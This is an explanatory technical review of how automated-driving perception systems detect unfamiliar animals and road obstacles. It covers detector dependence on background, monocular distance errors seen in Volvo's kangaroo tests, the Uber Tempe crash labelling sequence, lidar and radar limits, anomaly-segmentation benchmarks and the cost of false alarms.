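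The researchers labelled about 158,000 frames from 572 video clips and fine-tuned eight detectors pretrained on COCO. They scored each detector at the threshold where the share of animals it found equalled the share of its boxes that were correct, with both shares averaged over the species. A score of 60% means that, on average across species, the detector found 60% of the animals and 40% of its boxes were wrong.

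The main comparison used two training sets with the same species and about 1,000 frames of each. When the frames came from 33 complete clips and the test used the other 539, the detectors scored between 35% and 60%. When the frames came from all the clips, and so included nearly every background in the test, the scores were almost perfect.

The two tests differed in more than background. Frames from one clip usually show the same animal in the same light, so the second test was easier in several ways. The 33 clips also include only about four per species, so there is little variety in the animals themselves. The experiment shows that detectors can fail on new footage of a familiar species, but the gap overstates the effect of background alone.

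In the same study, detectors gained little from more frames of the same scene. Three of the detectors scored about 90% after training on one frame from each of 67 clips per species, and using ten frames per clip improved this only slightly. Training on about 1,200 frames per species from the first 5% of every clip also worked better than training on 10,000 frames from a smaller number of complete clips. Detectors again had an advantage if they were trained on the clips that supplied the test frames. The results suggest that a company with a fixed labelling budget would do better to label a few frames from many encounters than many frames from a few.

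The detectors failed in different ways. YOLOv3, one of the faster detectors in the test, tended to associate a background with an animal. If a kind of scene appeared in the training images of bears but not of deer, it might label a deer in that scene as a bear. When Singh and colleagues accepted any animal label as correct, YOLOv3's score in the hard test more than doubled. The other detectors more often missed the animal altogether. YOLOv3's errors would matter less in practice, because a bus driver needs to know that an animal is ahead more than which animal it is.

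The researchers also tried to recover missed animals by tracking them from frame to frame. This can help if a detector finds an animal once and then loses it for several frames, but that seldom happened. Tracking found slightly more animals, but not enough to justify the extra false alarms, and the same was true of combining the results of three detectors. A car approaching an animal that its detector has missed may therefore gain little from waiting a few more frames, unless the animal's appearance changes as the car gets closer.

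Real pictures of moose beside runways are hard to find, so Singh and colleagues cut animals out of existing images and pasted them into 14 airport scenes and 12 highway scenes. Each species appeared in three poses in each scene, which gave 78 training images per species. Detectors trained on these composites performed better than detectors trained on 1,000 real photographs or 20,000 real video frames per species. Cutting out the animals with rough automatic outlines worked as well as using careful manual ones, but composites made without an outline, by blending a whole rectangle into the scene, gave worse results than real images.

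The test images, however, were also composites. They combined the same 26 scenes and the same small stock of cut-out animals in ways that the training set had left out. The result therefore shows that composites can prepare a detector for particular places with particular animals pasted into them, but not that it would find a live moose there. The method also suits an airport better than a rural road network, because a patrol vehicle drives past the same fences every day and engineers can photograph them all in advance.

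### The same animals at new camera locations

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) had already studied the effect of location using camera traps, the fixed cameras that biologists leave in the wild to photograph passing animals. Each camera's background stays nearly constant, so familiar places are easy to compare with new ones. They used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained networks on ten locations, then tested them on other days at the same locations and at nine new ones. The species were largely the same throughout.

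| Task | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the animal, whole image | 19% errors | 41% errors |
| Naming the animal, cropped to its box | 8% errors | 20% errors |
| Finding the animal | about 77% average precision | about 71% average precision |

Cropping removed most of the background and halved the errors, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at the training locations. A cropped image still contains some background, and lighting and camera angle also change with location. Adding more images from the same locations hardly helped. Networks trained on a quarter, half and all of the images from each training location correctly identified 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4% of the cropped animals at new locations.

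The smaller drop in finding animals is encouraging for driving, where finding the animal matters more than naming it. When Beery and colleagues took the most confident detection from each short burst of images, average precision rose to about 85% at both familiar and new locations, but additional frames helped little in Singh and colleagues' tests. One likely reason for the difference is that camera traps take about one picture a second, which gives an animal time to turn or step out from behind a bush. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 m in that second. Its cameras record many more frames over that distance, but neighbouring frames are nearly alike.

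The average also doesn't show how many false detections the detectors produced when set to find most of the animals. To find 95% of them, the detectors needed a threshold so low that only about 1% of the reported boxes were correct, and no planner could brake for every box.

Beery and colleagues also illustrate how background can affect recognition. A commercial image-tagging service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a picture of cows on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal.

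*The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) made the task harder by adding a new region with species absent from the training data, and concluded that the methods of the time could not handle such a change. Researchers still use Beery and colleagues' images in such tests. *WildIng* (2026) combines them with pictures from the Serengeti to test recognition across continents.

### Dependence on background in current detectors

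Detectors have improved a good deal since 2020, but they still depend on background. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) cut objects out of COCO photographs, pasted them into other natural scenes, and ran five detectors, including the recent YOLO26M and RF-DETR, on the results. The number of missed objects rose by between 90% and 227%, with increases of 159% for YOLO26M and 184% for RF-DETR. These are relative increases, so even a detector that misses few objects can show a large one.

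YOLO26M's average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, fell by only about 7% on the new backgrounds, partly because its false alarms dropped by almost half. This figure alone would greatly understate the effect of the new backgrounds.

To measure how unusual each pairing was, Zlotnikov and colleagues compared how often an object and a type of scene appear together with how often they would do so by chance. For object o and scene s, the formula is

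match = log₂[P(o,s) / (P(o)·P(s))] / (−log₂ P(o,s))

where P is the share of images that contain the object, the scene or both. Suppose 2% of images contain a cow, 1% show a beach and 0.002% show both. By chance, 0.02% would show both, so the pairing is ten times rarer than chance, and the formula gives about −0.21. A value of 0 means that the two appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they always appear together.

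In the worst-matched fifth of the pasted images, the share of objects with any candidate box fell by 22.5%. Where the detector still produced a box, its score fell by only 3.3% on average. Most of the loss therefore occurred before the threshold was applied, and lowering the threshold recovered only part of it. Detectors did best when object and scene matched moderately well. They lost some candidate boxes even in the best-matched scenes, possibly because the pasted object had the wrong lighting, size or position for the scene.

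Pasting can leave visible traces, so the researchers also checked more than 36,000 objects in unaltered photographs. Detectors missed between 29% and 66% more objects in the worst-matched fifth than in the middle fifth. This supports the finding, though objects in odd places may also be smaller or partly hidden. Shrinking an object within its original photograph, roughly as distance would, increased misses by 106% on average. Rotating it increased them by 94%, which may be relevant to detecting a deer in mid-leap.

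All five detectors were trained on COCO's everyday photographs, and Zlotnikov and colleagues did not test them on driving scenes. City driving images show a narrower range of backgrounds, so a detector trained only on them could well depend more on the background. Pretraining on more varied images may reduce this dependence.

Removing the influence of background altogether would be a mistake. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review, points out that surroundings help people identify partly hidden or ambiguous objects and help a detector narrow its search. A pedestrian 80 m away at dusk may be only a small smudge in the image, so its position at the edge of the road is useful evidence that it is a person. However, the same use of position can make a detector less likely to recognise a cow lying in the carriageway.

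Training can make a detector rely less on an object's usual surroundings. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained a YOLO detector after adding about 11,000 altered images, which made up about 9% of the training set. Some had new backgrounds, and others had objects moved, rotated or resized. On ordinary photographs, the retrained versions missed between 9% and 21% fewer objects than a version trained without the altered images, and they also did better on altered images. A driving company could do the same by pasting deer into its own recordings of country roads. It would still need labelled pictures of each animal, so the method can help a detector find known species in more places but can't add species that the engineers left out.

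## Judging the distance and movement of an unfamiliar animal or road user

Once a detector has put a box around an animal, the system still has to estimate how far away the animal is and where it will be over the next few seconds. Both estimates can be badly wrong for an unfamiliar animal, even if the box fits perfectly.

### Distance from a single camera

A single image contains no direct measurement of depth, so the software has to estimate distance from other clues, such as apparent size. If an animal of height S appears s pixels tall in the image, its distance is f·S/s, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. This estimate is accurate only if the software uses the right value for S. If it uses 2 m for a kangaroo that is 1.5 m tall, the estimated distance will be a third too large.

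The other clue is where the object meets the ground. Suppose a level camera is at height H above a flat road. A point on the road at distance Z appears y = f·H/Z pixels below the horizon, so the software can calculate

distance = f·H/y

The formula doesn't include the object's size or species, so it should work as well for a llama as for a car. But it fails if the object's lowest visible point is above the ground. If that point is at height b, it is only H − b below the camera and appears f·(H − b)/Z pixels below the horizon. Software that still assumes ground contact then gets

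apparent distance = true distance × H/(H − b)

The focal length cancels out, so a sharper camera does not reduce the error. For a camera at 1.4 m and an animal 30 m away, the results are:

| Height of lowest visible point | Apparent distance |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 30 m |
| 0.3 m | 38 m |
| 0.5 m | 47 m |
| 0.7 m | 60 m |
| 1.0 m | 105 m |

At a height of 1.4 m, the lowest point is level with the horizon and the formula gives no distance. An animal standing on the ground can also cause this error. Long grass may hide the bottom 0.3 m of a deer's legs, or the software may miss the thin legs and treat the belly as the lowest edge.

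The formula is also sensitive to the camera's angle. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the feet of an animal 60 m away appear only 23 pixels below the horizon. If the software does not correct for the car's tilt, the estimate rises to about 96 m when the nose dips by half a degree and falls to about 44 m when it lifts by the same amount.

A network that learns to estimate depth may learn from its training data to judge an object's distance by its vertical position in the image. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested MonoDepth, a network trained on the KITTI set of German driving images. They pasted cars into pictures at different sizes and positions. Changing only a car's vertical position changed the estimated distance, but changing only its size did not. The network also gave a distance for a plain black triangle, which seemed to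 depend on the triangle's lowest point.

MonoDepth could estimate the distance to some shapes it had never seen, but not reliably. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a dog and a fridge into road scenes, the network's depth map showed flat road where they stood. When they added a dark shadow under each one, the network detected it, probably because nearly every car in KITTI has such a shadow. An animal in mid-leap has no shadow touching its feet, so the network might miss it. The experiment covered one network and one dataset, and newer networks trained on more varied images may rely on other clues.

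### Volvo's kangaroo tests

The ground-contact error closely matches what Volvo reported from Australia in 2017. David Pickett, the company's technical manager there, said a kangaroo looked further away in mid-air and then closer when it landed. Just Auto, a motor industry news site, says the problem arose because the software used the road surface as a reference point. Gilboy, in *Volvo’s Self-Driving Cars Can’t Understand Kangaroos*, adds that Swedish tests had not revealed this weakness because moose stay fairly level as they move.

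The error also distorts the animal's apparent speed. Suppose a kangaroo takes off 60 m from a car travelling at 100 km/h, and its feet rise to 0.7 m. They reach that height after 0.38 s, when the car is 49.5 m away but the formula gives 99 m. When the kangaroo lands 0.38 s later, the true and apparent distances are both 39 m. In about three-quarters of a second, the animal seems to retreat by 39 m and then come 60 m closer. A tracker could easily treat such readings as noise or as two different objects.

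News reports often described this as a failure of self-driving cars. Just Auto reported that the test vehicles were prototypes for autonomous driving, but that their animal detection had evolved from City Safety, Volvo's driver-assistance system. In its 2015 press release announcing the research, Volvo Cars described a system that would warn an inattentive driver and then brake hard, and said that it was not meant to take responsibility away from drivers. Volvo had also expected some difficulty. Before any local testing, CarAdvice's *Volvo Animal Detection* reported that the first version would not help drivers avoid kangaroos.

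The ground-contact error can't be the whole explanation, because the system also had a radar, which measures distance directly. Volvo has not said publicly how the software combined the two sensors. It may have braked only when they agreed, and failed to match an animal the camera placed at 60 m with one the radar placed at 30 m. The World Economic Forum reported that Volvo still had no reliable way to detect kangaroos after 18 months of study.

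A later, undated page from Volvo's owner's manual, *Detection of obstacles with City Safety*, gives elk and horses as examples of large animals that the system can detect. According to the page, the system works best when the animal is side-on and moving in a way that is normal for its kind, and it cannot detect large animals that run or move quickly. That would exclude most hopping kangaroos.

In August 2026, Volvo Cars announced a Large Animal Alert for three models in Europe, the United States and Canada. When one car detects a large animal on or near the road, the system warns other connected cars nearby. Autocar's *New Volvos now able to warn other cars of animals* gives deer and sheep as examples. The alert gives drivers further back more time to react, but the first car still has to detect the animal by itself. The announcement does not mention kangaroos or list Australia as a market.

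### Stereo, lidar and radar

Other sensors can measure the distance to a kangaroo in mid-air without assuming that it touches the ground. A stereo system compares images from two cameras a known distance B apart. A nearby object appears in slightly different positions in the two images, and if the difference is d pixels and the focal length is f pixels, the object's distance is f·B/d. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 30 cm apart, a kangaroo at 30 m produces a difference of 10 pixels whether it is standing or jumping. An error of half a pixel in measuring that difference changes the calculated distance by about 1.5 m at 30 m and about 6 m at 60 m, because the distance error grows with the square of the distance.

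Lidar and radar measure distance by timing a reflected signal. Light takes 200 billionths of a second to travel 30 m and back, and a kangaroo's height above the road does not affect this measurement. Radar can also directly measure how fast an object is approaching.

| Method | Estimate for a kangaroo at 30 m with its feet 0.7 m up | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| One camera, ground contact | 60 m | Assumes contact with a flat road |
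| One camera, known size | 40 m if the system expects an animal a third taller | Needs the right size |
| Learned depth from one image | Up to 60 m if the network relies on ground contact | Depends on the training images |
| Stereo cameras | About 28.5 to 31.5 m | Less accurate at long range |
| Lidar | About 30 m | Few laser points on a small, distant animal |
| Radar | About 30 m | Weak echo from animals, imprecise direction |

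Whether a car has a good sensor depends partly on commercial factors. Volvo fitted lidar to its EX90 and then dropped it from that model and the ES90 for 2026. According to Smy's *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes*, Volvo blamed its supplier for failing to meet contractual obligations and said the cars would be just as safe without lidar.

### From past positions to a predicted path

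Even with an accurate distance in one frame, the system needs the tracker's record of earlier positions to work out where an animal is going. A longer record makes the speed estimate much more accurate. Suppose each position has a typical error of 0.2 m and the system processes ten frames a second. A speed calculated from two successive frames has a typical error of about 2.8 m/s, twice walking pace. Fitting a line through 11 frames, or one second of tracking, reduces this to about 0.2 m/s.

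Many prediction systems combine this record with expectations based on the object's class. They may assume that a car will follow its lane or that a pedestrian near a crossing may use it. These expectations help when the record is short or a road user is about to turn, but if the label is wrong, the system applies the wrong expectations. If it labels a horse and rider as a cyclist, it might predict a straight path along the edge of the road and not allow for the horse shying sideways.

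### Changing labels in the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90 with lidar, radar and cameras, was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records in detail how the software labelled her.

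| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
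| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the prediction software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so the system repeatedly estimated the woman's movement from scratch even though it had tracked her for several seconds. When a label lasted long enough to produce a moving path, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would continue along that lane, but she was walking across it. Objects labelled "other" had no expected goal, so the software treated them as stationary and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's path.

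The software also did not explicitly account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it continuously detected that person and labelled them as a pedestrian. It never labelled the woman as a pedestrian, so this omission did not directly cause the wrong predictions in the table. Even if it had sometimes labelled her correctly, that might not have helped if the label kept changing.

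The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. With a delay of 0.5 s and firm braking, a car at that speed needs about 35 m to stop, and the Uber car was nearly 50 m away when the "bicycle" label first appeared. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed.

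That change would help with an unfamiliar animal too, because its label is likely to vary from frame to frame. But past movement is little help in predicting what a deer that has been standing still will do. If the deer is 5 m from the lane and accelerates towards it at 5 m/s², it will be in the lane 1.4 s later. A car at 100 km/h covers 39 m in that time and needs 62 m to stop, so the system may have to slow down before the deer moves. If it slowed down for every animal beside the road, it would have to drive slowly past every field of grazing sheep, so it needs some way to estimate which animals are likely to run out.

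### Research on predicting animal movement

Little published research addresses this problem. In *Forecasting Motion in the Wild*, Thakkar, Ginosar and colleagues (2026) note that computer vision researchers have studied behaviour prediction for driving extensively, but relatively few have tried to forecast animal motion. They trained their system on about 300 hours of wildlife video. It follows many points on an animal's body for four frames, then predicts how they will move over the next 28 frames, or just under two seconds. The same model handles every species, so it does not depend on a class label.

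On the clips with the most movement, about 26% of the model's predicted points were close to their true positions, compared with 12% for a rule that each point keeps its current speed. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because it was scored on the best of five predictions and the rule made only one. On the full test set, the model scored 60%, while a rule that the animal stays still scored 54%. Most animals in the videos hardly moved, so a high average score is weak evidence that a system can predict the few that suddenly run.

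Training on many species seems to help. For fast movement, a version trained and tested only on lions, tigers and leopards scored about 21%, while the version trained and tested on all species scored 26%. The two were tested on different clips, but the simple rules did no better on the wider set, so Thakkar and colleagues attribute the gain to transfer between species. Encouragingly for rare animals on roads, the model also produced plausible movement for caribou, which made up only 0.025% of the training data.

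A driving system could not use these predictions directly because they describe movement within the image, not in metres along a road. The method of removing camera motion also requires the camera to be stationary or far from the animal. In addition, wildlife footage contains few animals reacting to an approaching car. A horse may shy at the car, so its predicted path should depend on the car's planned speed and passing distance.

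Herds are also difficult to predict because their members influence one another. Suppose each of ten sheep beside a road has a 5% chance of stepping out in the next few seconds. If they move independently, the chance that at least one steps out is about 40%. If they only ever move together, there is a 5% chance that all ten step out at once. A predictor that treats each sheep separately cannot distinguish these cases, and may predict that the rest will stay on the verge after the first sheep has crossed.

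## Detecting obstacles without naming them

A car can avoid a llama without identifying it as one, because the animal takes up space, reflects laser light and looks different from tarmac. Several kinds of software use these properties to detect obstacles, and each makes different mistakes.

### Measuring shape with lidar and radar

Lidar produces a point cloud, a set of 3D positions where laser pulses reflected. The software fits a surface to the lowest points, removes the points on that surface, and groups the rest by how close together they are. Each group becomes an obstacle with a position and a rough size, but no class. These steps need no training, so they don't depend on which animals appear in the driving data.

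The range depends on how many pulses hit the animal. If neighbouring pulses are Δθ apart horizontally and Δφ apart vertically (in radians), an animal with visible area A at distance R returns about

points = A / (R² · Δθ · Δφ)

Suppose the pulses are 0.1° apart horizontally and 0.2° vertically, and the software ignores groups of fewer than ten points as noise.

| Animal | Visible area | Points at 30 m | Points at 60 m | Greatest range |
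|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer, side-on | 0.6 m² | 109 | 27 | 99 m |
| Deer, facing the car | 0.2 m² | 36 | 9 | 57 m |
| Fox, side-on | 0.15 m² | 27 | 7 | 50 m |

A car at 100 km/h needs 62 m to stop, so it could stop for the first deer but not for the second. Accepting smaller groups of lidar points would extend the range, but spray, insects and blowing leaves would then also count as obstacles. Country roads also have tall grass, overhanging branches, and crests and dips that the fitted ground surface may not follow. A steep rise can look like a wall, and an animal lying flat can be treated as part of the ground. The planner may still ignore an obstacle that is visible to lidar.

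Radar returns a list of reflections, each with a distance, a direction and an approach speed. Many systems filter out reflections from stationary objects, because otherwise the car might brake for every signpost and bridge. When a car travels at speed v, a fixed object at angle θ from the direction of travel approaches at v·cos θ. A deer standing in the road does the same, so the filter may remove it. A deer crossing at right angles directly ahead is also hard to distinguish from a stationary object, because its movement adds almost nothing to the approach speed. Radar can also misplace the animal, since a direction error of 2° at 60 m shifts its measured position by about 2 m, enough to put it on the verge when it is in the lane.

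### Predicting which space is full

Occupancy prediction estimates which parts of the space around the car are filled, whatever fills them. The input is usually images from several cameras, sometimes with lidar. The network projects image features into a 3D grid of cells, then estimates whether each cell is free or filled and which class of thing fills it. Engineers can produce most of the training labels by combining many lidar scans. Cells that contain lidar points count as filled, and cells that pulses passed through count as free.

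The class list often includes a "general object" class for anything that fits no other class. Ideally, the network marks a llama as a block of general-object cells of roughly the right size, and the planner steers around them or stops. But the network learns this class from examples too, and if most of them are bins and barriers, it may label the llama as vegetation or mark its cells as free. The vegetation label does less harm, because a planner should avoid bushes too. Animals also tend to have poorer training labels than walls, because combining scans smears anything that moved between them.

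Longer range and finer detail both take a lot of computing power. A common research grid divides a space 80 m long, 80 m wide and 6.4 m high into 640,000 cells, each 40 cm across. The car is in the middle, so the grid ends 40 m ahead, well short of the stopping distance from 100 km/h. Doubling the grid's length and width takes four times as many cells, and halving the sides of each cell takes eight times as many. A fox fills only a few 40 cm cells, so missing it barely changes the average loss during training.

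### Marking unfamiliar pixels

Anomaly segmentation starts with a network that assigns every pixel of a camera image to a class such as road, vegetation or car. It then scores how badly each pixel fits all of the classes. The simplest rule is

anomaly score = 1 − highest class probability

If the network gives a pixel a 97% probability of being road, the score is 0.03. If it gives a pixel on a llama a 40% probability of being vegetation and 35% of being a person, the score is 0.60. Software marks the pixels above a threshold and joins neighbouring ones into regions. The output is an outline in the image, which doesn't identify the object or give its distance.

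This rule fails when the network confidently assigns the wrong class. *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019) is one attempt to avoid this problem. A second network redraws the scene using only the predicted classes, and a third compares the result with the original. If the first network labelled the llama as vegetation, the redrawn scene has a bush in its place, and the mismatch produces a high score.

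Many later methods train on artificial anomalies. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a technique that cuts objects out of COCO photographs, resizes them at random and pastes them into Cityscapes street scenes. COCO has ten animal classes, so a network trained this way may have learned to treat cows and horses as anomalies, which would make a cow only partly new to it.

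Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, argue that such pasting teaches a network to look for odd textures. They instead made more than 6,000 training images by moving objects that already belonged to Cityscapes scenes onto the road, so the network has to learn that an object is in the wrong place. This could help with livestock, because an unusual location makes a closed-set detector more likely to miss a cow but gives this network evidence that something is wrong.

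Other methods need no anomaly training at all. Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, used SAM 2, a large pretrained network that outlines whatever a user points to. Their method works as follows:

1. The software gives SAM 2 three points low in the image, where the road should be, two points higher up that it should exclude, and a box around the bottom 70% of the image.
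2. SAM 2 outlines the road, and the software marks areas where its confidence is low.
3. The software deletes tiny fragments and large regions touching the bottom edge, which are usually the car's own bonnet.
4. A second pretrained network estimates depth. If a region is at the same depth as the ring of road around it, the software deletes it as a flat feature such as a manhole cover.

On one set of street videos, the clean-up raised the F1 score from 2.9% to 33.7%. This score combines the share of objects found with the share of reports that are correct. The method searches only the road, which is its main limitation for rural driving. A deer on the verge is outside the search area until it steps onto the road, and by then there may be little room left to brake.

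### Average precision and false positives

Researchers usually compare these methods with two measures. Both depend on the threshold above which a pixel counts as anomalous. Precision is the share of marked pixels that really are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the method marks. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold changes:

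AP = ∫ precision d(recall)

A perfect method has an average precision (AP) of 100%, while random scores give an AP roughly equal to the share of pixels that are anomalous. The false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95) is the share of normal pixels that a method wrongly marks as anomalous when its threshold is set to detect 95% of the anomalous pixels, so a lower value is better.

RoadAnomaly, a test set released with the redrawing method, has 60 online images of animals, rocks, lost tyres and other objects on or near roads. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on it. The best result, from *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), is an AP of 95.21% and an FPR95 of 2.11%. Nayal and colleagues' own method, which uses no anomaly training, sorts pixels into five clusters by their features and marks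 a cluster if more than 30% of its pixels have low class scores. It reached an AP of 50.02% and an FPR95 of 61.55%. To mark 95% of the anomalous pixels, it would also have to mark well over half of the normal scene, which makes it useless for braking at that setting. Another training-free method in the comparison reached 85.60% and 9.80%, so lack of training doesn't fully explain the poor result.

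These rankings are less solid than the decimals suggest. Mu and colleagues list OoDDINO at 87.13% and 4.78% on RoadAnomaly, possibly because of a different model version or evaluation procedure. Their comparison also covers SegmentMeIfYouCan, a larger benchmark with separate tracks for anomalies anywhere in the scene and for obstacles on the road. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, in per cent:

| Method | RoadAnomaly | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
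|---|---|---|---|
| LARAD | 94.13 / 3.96 | 96.59 / 2.51 | 90.61 / 0.07 |
| UNO | 88.50 / 7.40 | 96.33 / 1.98 | 93.20 / 0.20 |
| MultiShiftSeg | 90.17 / 7.54 | 91.92 / 4.90 | 95.29 / 0.07 |
| OoDDINO | 87.13 / 4.78 | 85.60 / 7.70 | 94.50 / 0.05 |
| PixOOD | 96.39 / 4.30 | 68.88 / 54.33 | 88.90 / 0.30 |

No method leads on every benchmark. PixOOD has the best AP on RoadAnomaly but does far worse on the anomaly track, even though that track was developed from the same dataset. RoadAnomaly has only 60 images, so a few difficult ones can change a method's rank. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) left it out of its main experiments because it was too small.

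Methods have still improved a lot. When *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) launched the benchmark, the simple probability rule scored 28.0% and 72.0% on the anomaly track, and the best method scored 85.5% and 15.0%.

### What the benchmark scores leave out

A method can score highly on pixels and still miss animals, because a large animal close to the camera covers far more pixels than a small one further away. The best method at the launch had an AP of 85.5% but missed 115 of the 262 anomalous regions when Chan and colleagues required an overlap of more than half to count a region as detected. It also reported 421 false regions in 100 images.

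The anomalies in that track cover about 14% of the image on average. A deer with a visible area of 0.6 m² at 60 m covers about 170 pixels if the focal length is 1,000 pixels, or roughly 0.02% of a 1280 by 720 pixel image. If a method marked 95% of the deer and 2.51% of everything else, it would mark about 160 pixels correctly and 23,000 wrongly, so fewer than 1% of the marked pixels would belong to the deer. The benchmark's default processing, which entrants may replace, discards regions smaller than 500 pixels on this track, so it would delete the deer.

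Animals appear in 66 of the anomaly track's 100 images. The best method at launch scored 92.2% AP on images with only animals and 79.0% on images with only unusual vehicles, such as carriages, rickshaws and jet skis. A network trained to recognise cars may confidently label a horse-drawn carriage as a car. This lowers the carriage's anomaly score, but the label should still lead the planner to avoid it.

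The obstacle track is closer to what a driver faces because all its obstacles are on the road, but they are objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Of its 327 main images, 33 show gravel roads and 66 show asphalt in a village and forest, so about 30% resemble rural driving. Chan and colleagues put night and extreme weather into a separate set of 85 images and kept it out of the main scores. The AP of the leading method at the time fell from 85.1% to 41.0% on the night images. The anomaly track lists only clear and snowy conditions, so neither track's main score measures performance in the dark.

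### Searching by description

An open-vocabulary detector finds objects from text descriptions and marks each one with a named box or outline. An image network turns each candidate region into a list of numbers, and a text network turns each description into a list of the same length. Training on captioned photographs makes the lists for matching images and text similar. CLIP, the best-known network of this kind, was trained on 400 million image–text pairs. The detector compares each region's list with that of every description, then uses softmax to turn the similarities into probabilities. Engineers can add "a llama on a road" to the descriptions without collecting labelled images of llamas.

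The probabilities still add up to 100%, as they do in a closed-set detector, so the choice of descriptions matters. If the list contains only road users, the detector has to match the llama to one of them. A broad description such as "an animal" covers many species but may fit each one less closely than its exact name would. No description will help if the detector doesn't propose a region around the animal.

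*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) uses CLIP as a second check on anomaly segmentation. The software looks for gaps in the area that a segmentation network marks as road, cuts out each gap and compares it with descriptions of 19 known classes. If any class has a probability above 80%, the software treats the object as known and lowers its anomaly score. Otherwise, it reports an anomaly. On a test set of small objects on German streets, this method raised AP from 17.2% to 67.4%, and adding general descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road" raised it to 75.0%. On RoadAnomaly, AP rose only from 73.2% to 75.6%, and FPR95 stayed at about 29%. The software would also lower the anomaly score of an animal that CLIP confidently mistakes for a person, although the ordinary detector might then report the animal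 as a pedestrian.

To brake at the right moment, the car also needs the object's position in three dimensions. It can estimate this from the median distance of the lidar points inside the 2D box, but the estimate can be wrong for a thin or distant animal. If a deer stands 50 m away in front of a hedge at 60 m, and only 40% of the points in the box hit the deer, the median gives the distance to the hedge. Using only the points inside an outline of the animal reduces this error. A 3D test of unseen classes is harder than a 2D one because the system has to place the animal correctly in space as well as find it and match it to a description.

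### The cost of false alarms

Lowering the threshold in any of these methods causes more false alarms, as it does in a closed-set detector, and even a small error rate can cause frequent false alarms when the system checks every frame. At ten frames a second, one false alarm per 100,000 frames makes the car brake needlessly about every 2.8 hours. To limit needless braking to once in 10,000 hours, the system must produce no more than one false alarm per 360 million frames.

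By State Farm's figure, one American driver in 145 hits an animal each year. At that rate, someone who drives an hour a day would hit an animal about once in 53,000 hours. In that time, a system with a false alarm every 2.8 hours would brake needlessly about 19,000 times. Hard braking on a fast road can cause a rear-end collision, and owners may switch off a system that often brakes for no reason.

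Requiring detections in several frames before braking can reduce both false alarms and missed animals. Suppose a method checks 10 frames per second, raises a false alarm in one frame out of 1,000 and detects a real animal in 80% of frames. If the car brakes only when the method detects an obstacle in at least three of the last five frames, and errors in different frames are independent, it detects the animal 94% of the time, and false alarms fall to about one per 100 million checks, or one every 2,800 hours. Filling the five-frame window can take up to half a second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 14 m.

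In practice, the errors are correlated across frames. A wet patch may look odd in every frame, and a half-hidden deer may go undetected in all of them. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) found that methods designed for single images give inconsistent results from one frame to the next. On one video benchmark, their own method had an FPR95 of 6.2%, against 22.8% for the best single-image method. But its F1 score for whole objects was only 14.7%, while one single-image method reached 46.7%. Moving animals are harder still. When Varghese and colleagues tested their tracker on videos of dogs, rolling balls and skateboards, its accuracy score was slightly negative, meaning its errors outnumbered the objects it was supposed to track.

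A driving system could also first check whether the whole image looks unusual. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends this because pixel-level methods still produce many false positives and perform worse outside the settings they were trained on. The car could then slow down moderately in unfamiliar surroundings and brake hard only for an obstacle it has located. However, a network trained in cities may find the whole scene on a country road unfamiliar, so the check could flag most of the journey as unusual.

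### Small and dark animals at night

Darkness makes these problems worse for an ordinary camera. When the distance to an animal doubles, the amount of headlight reaching it and the number of pixels it covers both fall to about a quarter. The contrast between a brown animal and wet tarmac may then be little more than the camera's noise, which is too little for software to recover the animal's outline.

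| Sensor | What it measures in the dark | Distance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | Reflected headlight | Estimated | Dark coats, especially beyond the beam |
| Thermal camera | Heat from the animal | Estimated | Warm roads and rocks, well-insulated or wet coats |
| Radar | Reflected radio waves | Measured | Animals standing still near other objects |
| Lidar | Its own reflected laser light | Measured | Fog and heavy rain, few points on small animals |

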